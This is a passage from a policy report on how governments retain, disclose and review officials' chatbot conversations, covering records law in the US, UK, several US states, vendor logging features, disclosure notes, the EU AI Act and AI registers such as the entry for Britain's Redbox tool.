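Two press accounts describe one line in the memo differently. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that agencies do not need to retain commercial software applications such as Gemini and ChatGPT. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* reports that "uses of" such programs are likely not federal records. If the second account were right, most federal employees' chats would fall outside the Act.

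The memo supports FedScoop's account. It treats software as a record when an agency builds it, but excludes "commercial software applications, such as Gemini and ChatGPT", provided that no agency employee or contractor created or significantly modified them. An appendix repeats that off-the-shelf software, including its AI algorithms, is not a record. Prompts and answers have their own entries in the memo, with no exception for commercial products, and the National Archives uses ChatGPT and Claude as examples when it explains how an agency can receive an answer. An agency therefore has to consider how its staff used ChatGPT's answers, even though it doesn't have to archive the software itself.

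### Britain and the information a body holds

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, published its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* in May 2026. Most of it concerns members of the public who use chatbots to write information requests. Its few sentences on officials' own chats are much plainer than the American memo.

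When staff use AI for work, their prompts and the information it generates are subject to the Freedom of Information Act if the public body holds them. Past conversations that a tool keeps count as recorded information, and the body must search the tool if a request covers them. The body can't withhold an answer just because it is wrong, but should tell the requester about any doubts about its accuracy.

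British officials therefore cannot exclude an exchange just because nobody used it. As long as the body held the conversation, a request would cover the two options the adviser discarded, unless an exemption applied.

According to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), public bodies "must" search an AI chatbot for requested information, but "should" transfer official information from it to a corporate information system, with appropriate retention periods. The ICO does not set those periods or define which exchanges contain official information. A department could therefore meet its duty to search and still have nothing to give the requester, because the chatbot had deleted everything after a month.

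### Washington State and personal accounts

The two national texts barely cover officials who use private accounts. Washington State Archives advises that people who use a personal AI account for agency business are creating public records and must retain them as they would on an agency account. In Washington, the rules would have applied to the adviser even on an unapproved app.

Lawyers elsewhere reach similar conclusions from more general laws. Coates' Canons' *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), on North Carolina, reasons that a document's content and purpose determine whether it is a public record, regardless of where it is kept. Storage by OpenAI or Google probably doesn't exempt a chat either. In a 2023 case, Charlotte argued that council members' survey answers were not its records because they existed only on a consultant's servers. The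 state's appeals court disagreed because the city had a contractual right to obtain them. A personal chatbot account is a harder case because the agency may have no contract with the company, and the log may exist only in a browser or a private history that the agency can't easily export.

How long to keep an exchange is less clear. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) tells staff to consider its subject and purpose. If staff used the chatbot as a sounding board, the exchange is transitory. If they used it to develop an ordinance or a strategic plan, they should keep the exchange as long as other records of that work. The archivists warn that it is "a strategy for chaos" to save everything in order to avoid the question.

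King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) turns this advice into specific retention periods for the county, which includes Seattle. Staff must keep exchanges for six years if they used them to develop policies, budgets or contracts, three years for emergency plans, and two years for press releases and internal reports. The guidance sets no minimum for exchanges used for "brainstorming and collaborating" or "drafting and editing".

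These categories overlap, because an official who asks a chatbot for policy options is both brainstorming and developing a policy. The official has to decide whether the exchange must be kept for six years or need not be kept at all. The county's Copilot Chat deletes conversations after 30 days, on the assumption that most are transitory. To keep one, an employee has to copy each prompt and answer into another document and file it. If the employee forgets, the conversation is deleted as if it had been judged transitory.

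Other bodies in the same state have taken different approaches. The University of Washington tells staff they can treat prompts and answers as transitory. MRSC thinks prompts are probably public records, because a state court decided in 2015 that logs of employees' internet use were. But it thinks prompts on their own probably don't have to be retained. Seattle is stricter. City employees must keep their prompts and answers or be able to retrieve them, and the city approves only tools that can export both.

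### Chats as notes in Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Two American states have ruled on the right of access, and in both the government largely won.

In September 2025 Josh Wood asked for the ChatGPT histories of everyone in the office of the mayor of Louisville, Kentucky. The city refused, calling them notes and preliminary drafts. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025), a decision on Wood's appeal, upheld the refusal. It treats prompts like jottings on a yellow pad. It exempts the answers as drafts because Louisville's policy requires a person to review everything that AI generates, so no answer can be final.

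The Kentucky Attorney General added that a chatbot's answer could still be a final document at an agency without such a policy. Brummett (2026), in *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, concludes that agencies that want to release only finished products should require human review and define AI in their policies as a drafting aid. A rule meant to make officials check a chatbot's work can therefore also prevent outsiders from finding out whether they did. The Attorney General relied on the existence of Louisville's policy and did not examine whether staff had followed it.

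In a larger case in Pennsylvania, the public broadcaster WITF asked for employees' ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen state agencies. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* reports that Governor Josh Shapiro's office claimed two exemptions, one for "notes and working papers" that are solely for an official's personal use and one for internal deliberations before a decision. In February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals against refusals, largely agreed with the governor's office.

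The state did release one chat, in which an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise a think tank's article on reforming land-use rules and then asked whether such reforms had worked in other states. ChatGPT praised the results in California, Oregon and Washington. Some of the article's proposals also appear in Shapiro's housing plan, though housing reformers commonly make them. The administration said that the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". That may well be true, but the chat isn't enough to confirm it, and the exemptions protect the kind of drafts that might be.

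The ruling does not let agencies withhold every chat log. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's newspaper association, told WPSU that each one is "presumptively public" until an agency proves it is exempt. Borough News (2026), a magazine for Pennsylvania's small municipalities, advises that work prompts may be records and that the official who handles records requests has to look for them.

Nobody seems to have appealed the February ruling, and no later Pennsylvania ruling on chatbots has come to light. Two rulings on related records were somewhat less favourable to the governor's office. In one, *Todd Shepherd and Broad and Liberty v. Pennsylvania Office of the Governor* (2026), the Pennsylvania Office of Open Records considered recordings of Shapiro's press interviews. It kept the transcripts closed on privacy grounds, but found that details such as the date and length of each recording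 were not exempt as "notes and working papers". If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, a requester might learn that an official talked to one for three hours before a decision, but not what the official or the chatbot wrote.

In the other ruling, dated 27 March, the Office of Open Records ordered the governor's office to produce the governor's browser history or describe a real search for it, according to Bucks Independence's *Shapiro's office doubles down*. Agencies may also have to describe a real search for chat histories before they can say that none exist.

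### One deleted chat under four sets of rules

Suppose an analyst uses a personal account to ask a chatbot for policy options, copies one into a briefing and deletes the chat that evening, before anyone has asked to see it. The Pennsylvania row has little in it because the February ruling was about access and did not decide what staff must keep.

| Rules | What must be kept | For how long | By whom | Was deleting the chat a breach? |
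|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | The briefing, including the option; probably not the prompt or the unused options | As long as the schedule for briefings requires; an intermediary record only until the briefing exists | The agency, which decides what is a record | Probably not |
| UK | Any official information in the chat should go into a corporate system | A period that the public body sets | The public body | Perhaps a departure from the ICO's advice |
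| Washington State | The exchange, if it helped to develop policy; nothing if it was brainstorming | In King County, six years or no minimum | The employee, who must copy it out and file it | Probably, if it counts as policy development |
| Pennsylvania | Not settled by the ruling | Not settled by the ruling | Not settled by the ruling | Not settled by the ruling |

Under all four, the option probably remains in the briefing, but the briefing doesn't have to show that a chatbot suggested it or what else the chatbot suggested. Washington comes closest to forbidding the deletion. Even there, the analyst could call the exchange brainstorming, and the employer may not know the account exists.

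The outcome would be different if the analyst had emailed the chat to a manager. A US agency would probably have a federal record, because the analyst had circulated the exchange and used it officially. A British department would hold a copy in its own email system. In King County, the rules for internal communications would apply, which typically set a retention period of two years. An analyst who is open about using AI is therefore more likely to leave evidence that others can later examine.

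### Are chats private notes?

Officials have a serious case for treating their chats as private. People think better when they can try out bad ideas in private. Kentucky's exemption exists to protect "full and frank discussion" among officials, and Brummett adds that disclosing early thoughts could stifle contrary opinions. A chatbot is a convenient place to ask a basic question or ask for the best case against the minister's policy. Officials who expected to read that request in a newspaper might stop making it, which would make their advice to the minister worse.

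Agencies would also have to keep a great many records. An official told FedScoop that AI had more than 3.4 million users across the US government in May 2026. If they used it only as often as transport staff in Queensland used QChat, about 24 conversations each in 17 months, they would produce nearly 60 million conversations a year. Most would probably be routine, like those in the Washington cities' logs.

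Storing the conversations would be easy. If each ran to 2,000 words, a year of them would fit on a portable hard drive, leaving aside uploaded documents. The harder work is finding the few that matter and removing private information before release. Some conversations are substantive, since about a fifth of the threads in *GovChat* were policy analysis.

A more basic problem with the yellow pad comparison is that a pad contains only what the official wrote on it, whereas a chatbot adds facts, arguments and options that the official may never have thought of. North Carolina's law covers records that officials have "made or received", and Coates' Canons treats prompts as made and answers as received. On this view, a prompt is like a private thought, and the answer is like a consultant's memo. Anyone assessing the answer as a source also needs the prompt, because the answer makes little sense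 without it.

Wood made a version of this argument in Kentucky, saying that typing into ChatGPT was a conversation with an outside entity. The Kentucky Attorney General replied, correctly, that ChatGPT was a software tool and not an external individual. But that also weakens the argument from candour for ChatGPT's answers. A colleague may grow timid if their advice becomes public, but a language model will not, so only the official's prompts need that protection.

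Zansberg compares chatbots to the people who help form a policy, and he thinks the public is entitled to know who those people are. He goes too far in extending this to the model's training data and algorithms, which a city that subscribes to ChatGPT does not have. But the comparison works for the prompts and answers. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, wanted local rules for data centres and found a set that another county had proposed. The article's title comes from the ChatGPT transcripts. Residents would have good reason to ask where the rules in an ordinance made this way came from, and the chat could help them find out.

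Chats can also contain evidence of misconduct. An employee of a city in Washington State asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "exclude" one software company "without explicitly saying so", and then for requirements that would "favor" another. According to Coates' Canons, some of the chatbot's wording appeared in the final call for bids, and the favoured company won a contract worth $2.7 million. The call for bids alone would have looked ordinary, so protecting staff candour is a poor reason to withhold a conversation like that.

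Much of the disagreement eases if keeping a chat is treated as a separate question from publishing it. The argument from candour is about who may read a chat and when, so it can justify closing the chat to the public for some years, but not destroying it. The Kentucky decision, however, quotes an older opinion that officials may destroy such notes "at will". An auditor or a parliamentary committee could still examine a closed record, though officials might be almost as guarded with an auditor as with a reporter.

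However, exchanges with AI are numerous and often trivial, which is a good reason to keep only some of them. North Carolina's retention schedules contain a usable test. Staff may destroy many drafts and working papers after the final version is approved, if these are "no longer necessary to support the analysis or conclusions of the official record". Under this test, staff could clearly delete a request to fix a spreadsheet. They would have to keep the pesticide adviser's chat because it was the only source for the three options.

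The analyst's exchange is harder to classify. The note had four sound citations and seemed to need no other evidence, so the analyst could have deleted the summary in good faith, without realising that it was the best evidence of what the chatbot had left out. For advice on a new rule, it would be safer to keep every related exchange until well after the decision. The committee asked its question two years later, which is within King County's six-year retention period for policy development records but long after Copilot Chat would have deleted the conversation.

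## Logs and disclosure notes

Even if the ministry had kept every exchange behind the pesticide advice, the committee might have learned little from them. The conversations would be hard to interpret without their dates, the name of the model and the twelve studies the analyst uploaded. Software can log most of this automatically, but a log doesn't show what the analyst did with the answers. That evidence has to come from drafts and from the analyst, who can add a disclosure note to the document explaining where and how they used AI.

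### What a log needs to contain

A log should record the user and time, the model and version, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, the files or web pages the tool retrieved, the answer, and the document the answer was used in.

The makers of workplace assistants offer their customers much of this. Microsoft lists the fields in the audit log for Copilot, its assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* describes what an employer can obtain from Claude Enterprise, the version of the Claude chatbot for large organisations. (Anthropic's dedicated government deployments use a separate system.)

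| Field | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Yes | Yes |
| Model and version | Yes | A model name for each chat |
| Hidden instructions | Only the name and version of a custom assistant | Not in the chat record |
| Prompt and answer | Stored outside the audit log | Yes, unless the user deletes the chat |
| Files and sources | Names of the files Copilot opened, and whether it searched the web | Uploaded files, some only as extracted text |
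| Document the answer fed | The open file, if staff used Copilot inside it | Documents made in the chat, with their versions, but not where staff pasted the text |

Copilot's audit log identifies each prompt and answer by number but doesn't include their text. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's security blog, explains that the text is in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox and that administrators need a separate search tool to retrieve it. Claude's activity feed likewise records who did what and when, but not what anyone wrote, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. A department that logs AI use may therefore have only a list of names and times, unless it has also arranged to keep the text.

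Hidden instructions, such as those agencies add to Queensland's QChat, are the biggest gap. The tool owner could mostly fill this gap by saving a dated copy whenever the instructions change, since one copy would cover every user. The vendor's own instructions are harder to get.

Copilot can also save "memories", which are facts about a user that it uses in later conversations. If one of these memories had included the pesticide analyst's earlier work on farm incomes, it might have affected the summary without appearing in the prompt. As davidrobbins explains, Microsoft stores memories separately from conversations, and an employer's retention rules and legal holds (orders to preserve evidence) do not protect them.

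The list of files can also be misread. If Copilot had opened all twelve pesticide studies but relied on only four, the log would still list all twelve. A committee that saw only the list might conclude that the summary covered all the evidence.

### What would be left after two years

Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit logs for 180 days by default, so the record of which model was used and which files it opened would probably be gone by the time the committee asked its question. The text of the exchange might survive in the analyst's mailbox, depending on the ministry's retention rules.

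OpenAI gives employers that use ChatGPT Enterprise time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, memories and the configuration of any custom versions of the chatbot. It keeps these compliance logs for only 30 days, so an employer that wants to keep them longer has to keep downloading them. Anthropic keeps its activity feed for six years and chats indefinitely, unless the employer sets a shorter period. But staff can delete their own Claude chats. The employer can then see that a chat existed and when the user deleted it, but can't recover the text.

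Google lets administrators, rather than individual users, decide whether to keep conversations with its Gemini app. Administrators could already search staff's conversations by user and date (Google, 2025). Google (2026) added retention rules that override deletion, so administrators can still read a chat after an official deletes it. These rules do not cover "Help me write", which drafts text directly in Gmail and Google Docs. A ministry could therefore have a complete record of an official's casual questions to Gemini but no equivalent record of a paragraph Gemini wrote in a briefing.

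None of these records would include the adviser's conversation on the train. Microsoft sells an add-on that logs staff's use of other companies' AI tools, but it relies on the employer's network or browser controls, which presumably would not cover a private phone. A personal account may have its own history, but the user controls it.

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation has a partial solution. Its AI policy, included in *Official information request* (2025), requires staff to use a ministry device and their work email address whenever they use AI for work, partly so that the ministry can respond to investigations and information requests. The ministry can then tell which accounts exist, but it does not automatically get the conversations, which may still be in an outside company's system.

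### From the answer to the advice

A complete log of the analyst's exchange with the chatbot would show the committee a question about costs, twelve uploaded studies and an answer that began with costs. The committee could not tell from the log whether the analyst put costs first because the chatbot had done so or because the manager always wanted them first. It also could not tell whether the analyst had judged the other eight studies weak or had never thought about them.

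Comparing the AI's answer with the finished note would help, as a similar comparison helped the reporters who examined the letter from Bellingham's mayor. Earlier drafts would help more, because they show when a passage appeared and what the official later changed.

Researchers have built editors that record how a document is written. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) logs each AI suggestion, whether the writer accepted or ignored it, and any later edits. Researchers can use this log to estimate how much of the final draft came from AI. *Humanly* (2026) describes a system that records a document's history and issues a sealed certificate, which a reader can compare with the author's claims about AI use. If a ministry's word processor kept such a record, a manager could see that an analyst had pasted in a paragraph and then corrected a figure.

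But the share of text that came from AI is a poor measure of influence. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), which reviewed policies on writing with AI, found one that limited AI-written text to 5% of a document. The pesticide adviser's three options might take up 30 words of a 900-word submission, or about 3%. They would fall within that limit even though the minister could choose only from those three.

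Under another policy in the same review, authors should report AI use if the tool gave them new ideas, even if they did not insert its text. It is right to ask advisers whether AI gave them new ideas, but software can't determine this. An official may read an option, close the chat and write it up in different words the next morning, and may no longer remember where it came from.

### How to design a note

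AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for politicians and officials address this problem by having staff start the record before they use a chatbot. In the guidelines' example, Alex, an official at a transport department, has to write a ministerial brief on traffic congestion. Alex first lists the main groups affected, their interests and the likely trade-offs, using only material the department already has, and sends the list to a manager, Morgan. Alex then marks everything added after using the chatbot. Morgan can compare the two versions and ask whether each change came from Alex or the chatbot.

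This gives the manager a record of what the official thought beforehand, which neither a log nor a draft can provide. It would have helped in the pesticide case. An adviser who had first written down the options would probably have included the plain ten-metre rule, and would then have had to cross it out.

The guidelines require one named owner for the chatbot's contribution and a different person to check it. The owner keeps a short record that answers three questions:

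- What did the chatbot contribute, and where did it influence the work?
- What did the owner accept, and what did the owner doubt or treat only as a starting point?
- Did the owner consider other options or ways of framing the issue, and how?

The checker can send the work back if these answers are missing. AlgorithmWatch exempts uses that can't affect the argument, such as copying data from documents into a table, though officials still have to check that the data is accurate.

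Michele Loi (2025) proposes a much more thorough method in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*. It is meant for academic ethics, where readers may care how an author reached an argument as well as whether it is sound. The record begins with a short declaration of AI use and an index, followed by an explanation of why the record is adequate, supported by material from the writing process and the paper's development. A reader should be able to find the human judgement, follow how the argument changed, and see reasons to believe the author understood and endorsed the result.

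Loi used this approach for the paper on how chatbots rate arguments from different sources, with one AI conversation to coordinate the writing and others to draft individual sections. Loi kept the sources behind claims, the instructions that shaped each draft and the decisions that changed it. Few officials could do all this for a two-page note, though a team writing a white paper over several months might. The most useful part for everyday government work is the list of decisions, which could be as short as "rejected the chatbot's third option because the law already forbids it".

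*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sets out principles of control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. It argues that disclosure should grow as AI's role moves from the wording of a policy to its substance. Using AI to correct grammar would need little or no explanation, while using it to propose the options would need a full one. Fourie and colleagues want disclosure because people should be able to understand how a policy came about. They don't think undisclosed AI use is plagiarism, because a language model is not an author whose work someone could steal.

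Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice. In a note at the end of their paper, they explain that they used a language model to criticise parts of the text, draft the summary table, do some final editing, and help collect and combine sources. They also say they verified all factual claims. The note is far more informative than a label, though they don't say what they changed in response to the model's criticism.

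It is hard to tell in advance whether a request will change only a document's wording or also its substance. The pesticide manager's request for a shorter note sounds like a change of wording, but the shorter version left out an important caveat. An official can usually decide how much to disclose only after comparing the two versions. Summarising evidence should count as a change of substance even before that comparison, because a summary always leaves something out.

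### A model note

For the pesticide briefing, a useful disclosure note might read:

> On 2 March I asked the ministry's chatbot to summarise twelve studies, including the cost to farmers. Its summary put costs first and relied mainly on four studies. I checked what it said about those four against the originals and corrected one figure. I have not read the other eight, which may support different conclusions. I kept the chatbot's order of points and did not try a prompt that left out costs. The full exchange is in the pesticide file. The analyst is the owner and the manager is the checker.

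After reading these 80 words, the manager could ask about the eight unread studies, the order of the points and the wording of the prompt. The manager would not learn about any of these from the label "AI was used in preparing this note", which would also apply if an official had only used a chatbot to fix the spelling.

Writing the note might also have changed the advice. An adviser who had to write "a chatbot suggested these three options, which do not include the ministry's own proposal" would probably have fixed the omission.

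But the note has to stay attached to the text, and 80 words would fill much of the manager's half-page. The manager could keep the part that most affects how much to trust the summary, "based mainly on four of twelve studies; the other eight not read", and file the rest. The manager and the adviser would each need to add a line about their own use of AI. Otherwise the minister would learn about only the first of the three chatbots.

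### What governments require

The US Army has one of the broadest logging rules. Its memo *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) makes the people who run AI systems responsible for capturing "input, output, iteration, interaction, feedback, and adaptation". This helps with the evidence problem because soldiers do not have to remember to save anything, and the iterations show how a request changed before the final answer. Trade press dates the memo to 26 August 2025, although the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, had told Breaking Defense (2025) in July that a records policy for AI had just been signed.

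The memo is less clear about which interactions count as records. In one paragraph, the US Army requires system owners to retain all user interactions as official records, but in the next it tells them to work out which parts qualify as records and to document their reasons. The National Archives' later guidance supports the narrower reading, since it does not treat a log as a record merely because a system retains it. The Army's rule also depends on a system having an owner the Army can instruct, so it would do little to preserve logs from private accounts.

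The US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed on 18 February 2026, focuses on disclosure. Official content that AI generated or "significantly influenced" should cite the AI, even if staff share it only for internal deliberation. A briefing note would therefore need a citation, which is unusual among government rules. The suggested wording is "This document was drafted with the assistance of", followed by the tool's name, month and year. This could help a reader look for the right log, but it does not show what the tool contributed.

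The US Department of the Interior treats record-keeping as a "best practice" rather than a firm duty. It lets staff use personal AI accounts for non-sensitive information unless other guidance forbids it. Its definition of sensitive information includes anything "pre-decisional", which should keep most draft advice out of those accounts. But an official could still ask a personal chatbot a general question, such as how other countries protect rivers from pesticides, and get a policy idea from the answer.

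New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation is stricter about disclosure. Any AI contribution "must be disclosed within the document", and formal documents must identify AI-generated text in a footnote. Such a rule would have covered the copied paragraphs in Everett's comprehensive plan. But a footnote can't mark an option that a chatbot left out, so an official would need to explain the omission in words.

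### Why the EU AI Act rarely applies

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems to record events automatically. Makers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which are high-risk because of how people use them. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

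Even then, the duties will usually not cover policy advice. Annex III lists specific uses in fields such as education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, most of which involve decisions about particular people. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not drafting a briefing or suggesting options to a minister. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a government uses it for something important.

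If the pesticide ministry used an AI system to rank job applicants, it would probably have to keep logs from December 2027, but the Act's high-risk rules would not require any if it used a chatbot to decide which options a minister saw. This makes sense for a law designed to protect individuals from harmful decisions about them, since a rejected applicant has a direct interest in the log. But a new pesticide rule can affect thousands of farmers and everyone who lives along the rivers. A government that wants logs of policy work will have to require them itself.

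### Watching staff

Logging everything that officials ask a chatbot is a form of surveillance. Someone reading the log can learn that an experienced economist had to look up a basic term, or that an official privately thinks the minister's plan is foolish. The Ministry for Regulation tells its staff to assume that another person can read their conversations with AI, which could make staff as guarded as if they expected those conversations to be published.

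A ministry can reduce this problem by separating the right to see that a conversation took place from the right to read it. Anthropic already has one type of access key that opens only the activity feed and another that opens the chats. A ministry could require a written reason and a second person's approval before anyone reads an official's conversations. It could also log each time someone reads them, as OpenAI logs requests to its compliance system, and ban the use of chats in performance reviews. Chats would still not be private, but officials would know who could read them and why.

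The logs would also make a lot of sensitive information easy to access. With the right key, an employer can fetch every Claude chat in its organisation that staff have not deleted. Anyone who stole that key could obtain draft policies, personal data and uploaded documents from every department that shared the system. Downloading ChatGPT's logs to keep them for longer creates another copy to protect.

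Keeping fewer records is the best protection. A ministry might delete most conversations after 90 days, first copying any that informed advice to ministers into the relevant policy file. It could keep the basic list of users and times longer, since that is much less sensitive. Officials would have to recognise which conversations to file, so the ministry would do well to make filing them a condition of sending the advice. A manager could then check that the conversations had been filed before approving the advice.

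A third worry is that logging will push staff towards personal accounts. Many already use outside tools for convenience, and logging would give them another reason, since their employer doesn't monitor their private phones. Staff with the most to hide would have the most reason to switch, so the log could end up recording mostly harmless use. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

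Banning personal accounts would help only if the approved tool was good enough to replace them, including on a phone. Staff might also accept logging more readily if it protected them. If the analyst were accused of choosing only the convenient studies, they could use the log to show that they had uploaded all twelve and asked for a summary of the evidence.

### Empty notes and the cost of honesty

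Officials who must add a disclosure note to every document will soon find a stock sentence that satisfies the rule. Loi describes how even honest authors can understate their AI use. They may apply a term such as "minimal editorial support" too broadly, or forget the chatbot's early suggestions because they later rewrote the text. They may also compare themselves with someone who accepted everything the chatbot wrote, or use a vague phrase like "AI tools were consulted during drafting". A chatbot could also write the disclosure note itself, including plausible human corrections that nobody made.

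Loi hopes to make such faking harder by having readers with different ideas of good work examine the record, because no single invented story would satisfy them all. That may work in philosophy, where scholars disagree about what authorship requires, but a briefing note usually has one busy checker. In a ministry, it is better to compare a few disclosure notes with the logs, because the software generates the logs automatically while officials write the notes themselves. For example, if an official claimed to have tried three different prompts, the log would show whether that was true.

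Asking for fewer, more specific notes would also help. An official can write "AI assisted with drafting" without thinking, but one who has read only four of twelve studies would have to lie deliberately to write "I read all twelve studies." Some officials would still lie, but at much greater risk than with a vague label.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it harms the reputation of people who are honest about using AI. Loi argues that authors suffer any such harm immediately, before they know whether their work will matter, and that the temptation to understate AI use is greatest for the most important work. Loi offers this as reasoning, not as an experimental finding, but Schilke and Reimann (2025), whom Loi cites, ran thirteen experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. The loss of trust occurred whether disclosure was voluntary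 or compulsory, but it was larger when somebody else exposed the AI use.

That last result gives officials a selfish reason to disclose, but only if they expect someone to find out. Officials who use a personal account and rewrite the AI's text may reasonably expect that nobody will. The experiments also did not involve ministers reading advice from officials they work with every week. A minister who already trusts an analyst might react less strongly, or be more disappointed.

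Some loss of trust is also appropriate. A manager who learns that the analyst read only four of twelve studies should have less confidence in the summary. But a bare label lowers confidence in the whole document without showing which part to doubt. A specific note could limit the loss of trust by separating the figures that the analyst checked from the studies that nobody read, although this would need testing.

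A ministry can also avoid singling out officials who use AI by requiring a disclosure in every briefing. Loi notes that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* requires a structured declaration in which authors choose between no AI use, limited use and substantial use. If every briefing had a similar field, all officials would answer the same question. Those who used AI would not have to add a special note, though readers might still trust them less.

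Finally, staff need to know that disclosing permitted AI use will not count against them. South Africa suspended two officials who had acknowledged undisclosed use of ChatGPT, and their colleagues could easily conclude that admitting nothing is safer. A fair rule would protect officials who disclose on time and treat deliberate concealment as the more serious fault. It would still hold officials responsible for invented references and careless work, because they would have little reason to check the text if adding a note cleared them of all blame.

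## Registers, shared tools and central review

Logs and disclosure notes help a committee that already has a particular briefing in mind. They are much less useful for detecting a tilt, which shows only when someone compares many briefings. Detecting one requires central review, in which a unit separate from the users examines AI use across many staff. Britain and the United States already collect some information about AI centrally and publish it in registers, which list the AI systems or uses that public bodies report. These registers contain very little about advice to ministers.

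### What the registers list

The British register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), has been mandatory for central government since February 2024. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) limits the duty to tools that deal directly with the public or "have a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". Each organisation searches for its own tools and writes its own entries, according to the UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

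The policy defines the phrase narrowly, to mean operational decisions about particular people, organisations or groups. It usually excludes models that support "broad government policy-making", even though a decision on pesticides, for example, affects the public. It also excludes individual civil servants' ad hoc use of tools like Microsoft Copilot, such as to summarise meetings, but includes a tool that summarises responses to a public consultation. A ministry would therefore have to register software that summarised farmers' letters about the ten-metre rule, but probably not the chatbot that summarised the twelve studies.

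Departments can leave out anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, such as details that would harm national security. They are supposed to blank out the sensitive fields and publish the rest. Agencies that do not serve the public directly are exempt altogether. The policy listed the National Infrastructure Commission, whose main job was to advise ministers, as a likely example.

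The American inventory lists uses of AI rather than tools. A 2020 law and a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require agencies to publish a list at least once a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*. There are "limited exceptions", according to OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, and agencies post only the uses they can release publicly. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half were in operation or on trial.

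A list of uses can reveal more about policy work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents and identify regulations to repeal. The public can learn of the practice from that disclosure, but anyone who wanted to know whether the tool had drafted a particular regulation would still have to ask.

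The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found the American lists incomplete. It compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the official requirements, and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. The lists have grown a great deal since that audit, partly because agencies report more of their AI uses. NASA's list went from about 18 entries to 425 in a year, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the government's total increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the total increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

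### Redbox in the register

Even a complete register entry for a general chatbot reveals little about the chatbot's influence. One example is the entry for Redbox, which was the British government's own chatbot. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Redbox, and DSIT published the entry on 28 April 2025.

The entry is long and fairly candid. In February 2025 about 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the prime minister's office used Redbox, with about 150 more joining each week. Users could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But DSIT answered "No" to the question about external suppliers, presumably because its own team had written the software around those models.

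Redbox processed 7,000 documents that month, including grant evaluations, invoices and policies, but DSIT did not list which policies. It wrote that Redbox had no "decision making process integration" and left "total autonomy to the user", but also that AI was "aiding in decision-making and policy development". These statements are compatible because no official procedure required anyone to consult Redbox, but officials could consult it about anything. DSIT's account therefore does not show whether Redbox influenced a particular policy, such as a housing bill.

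DSIT could not easily have found out either, because it kept what users entered for only 30 days and even administrators could not see it. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) describes a *New Scientist* story in which departments said they kept no records of the prompts.

The developers did review answers each month using one-to-five-star helpfulness ratings. DSIT did not explain how the developers could examine answers that administrators could not open. In any case, the pesticide analyst would probably have given five stars to a clear, accurate summary that put the costs first.

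### Why Redbox closed

At its peak in summer 2025, Redbox had more than 6,000 users, who each sent it about five messages a week. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's list of its publications, shows that the team announced Redbox's closure on 23 October. According to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, Redbox closed because the government had already bought Microsoft packages that included similar tools. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, later told a parliamentary committee that several pilots had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". Murray listed Redbox among the closed pilots. Teams are supposed to mark closed tools as retired in the register, but in February 2026 the entry for Redbox still described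 it as a pilot.

One branch of Redbox survived at the Department for Business and Trade, which had adapted the code for its own staff. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department's version became a set of specialised tools. One of these, the Submissions Checker, criticises the argument and evidence in papers for ministers, and a policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes".

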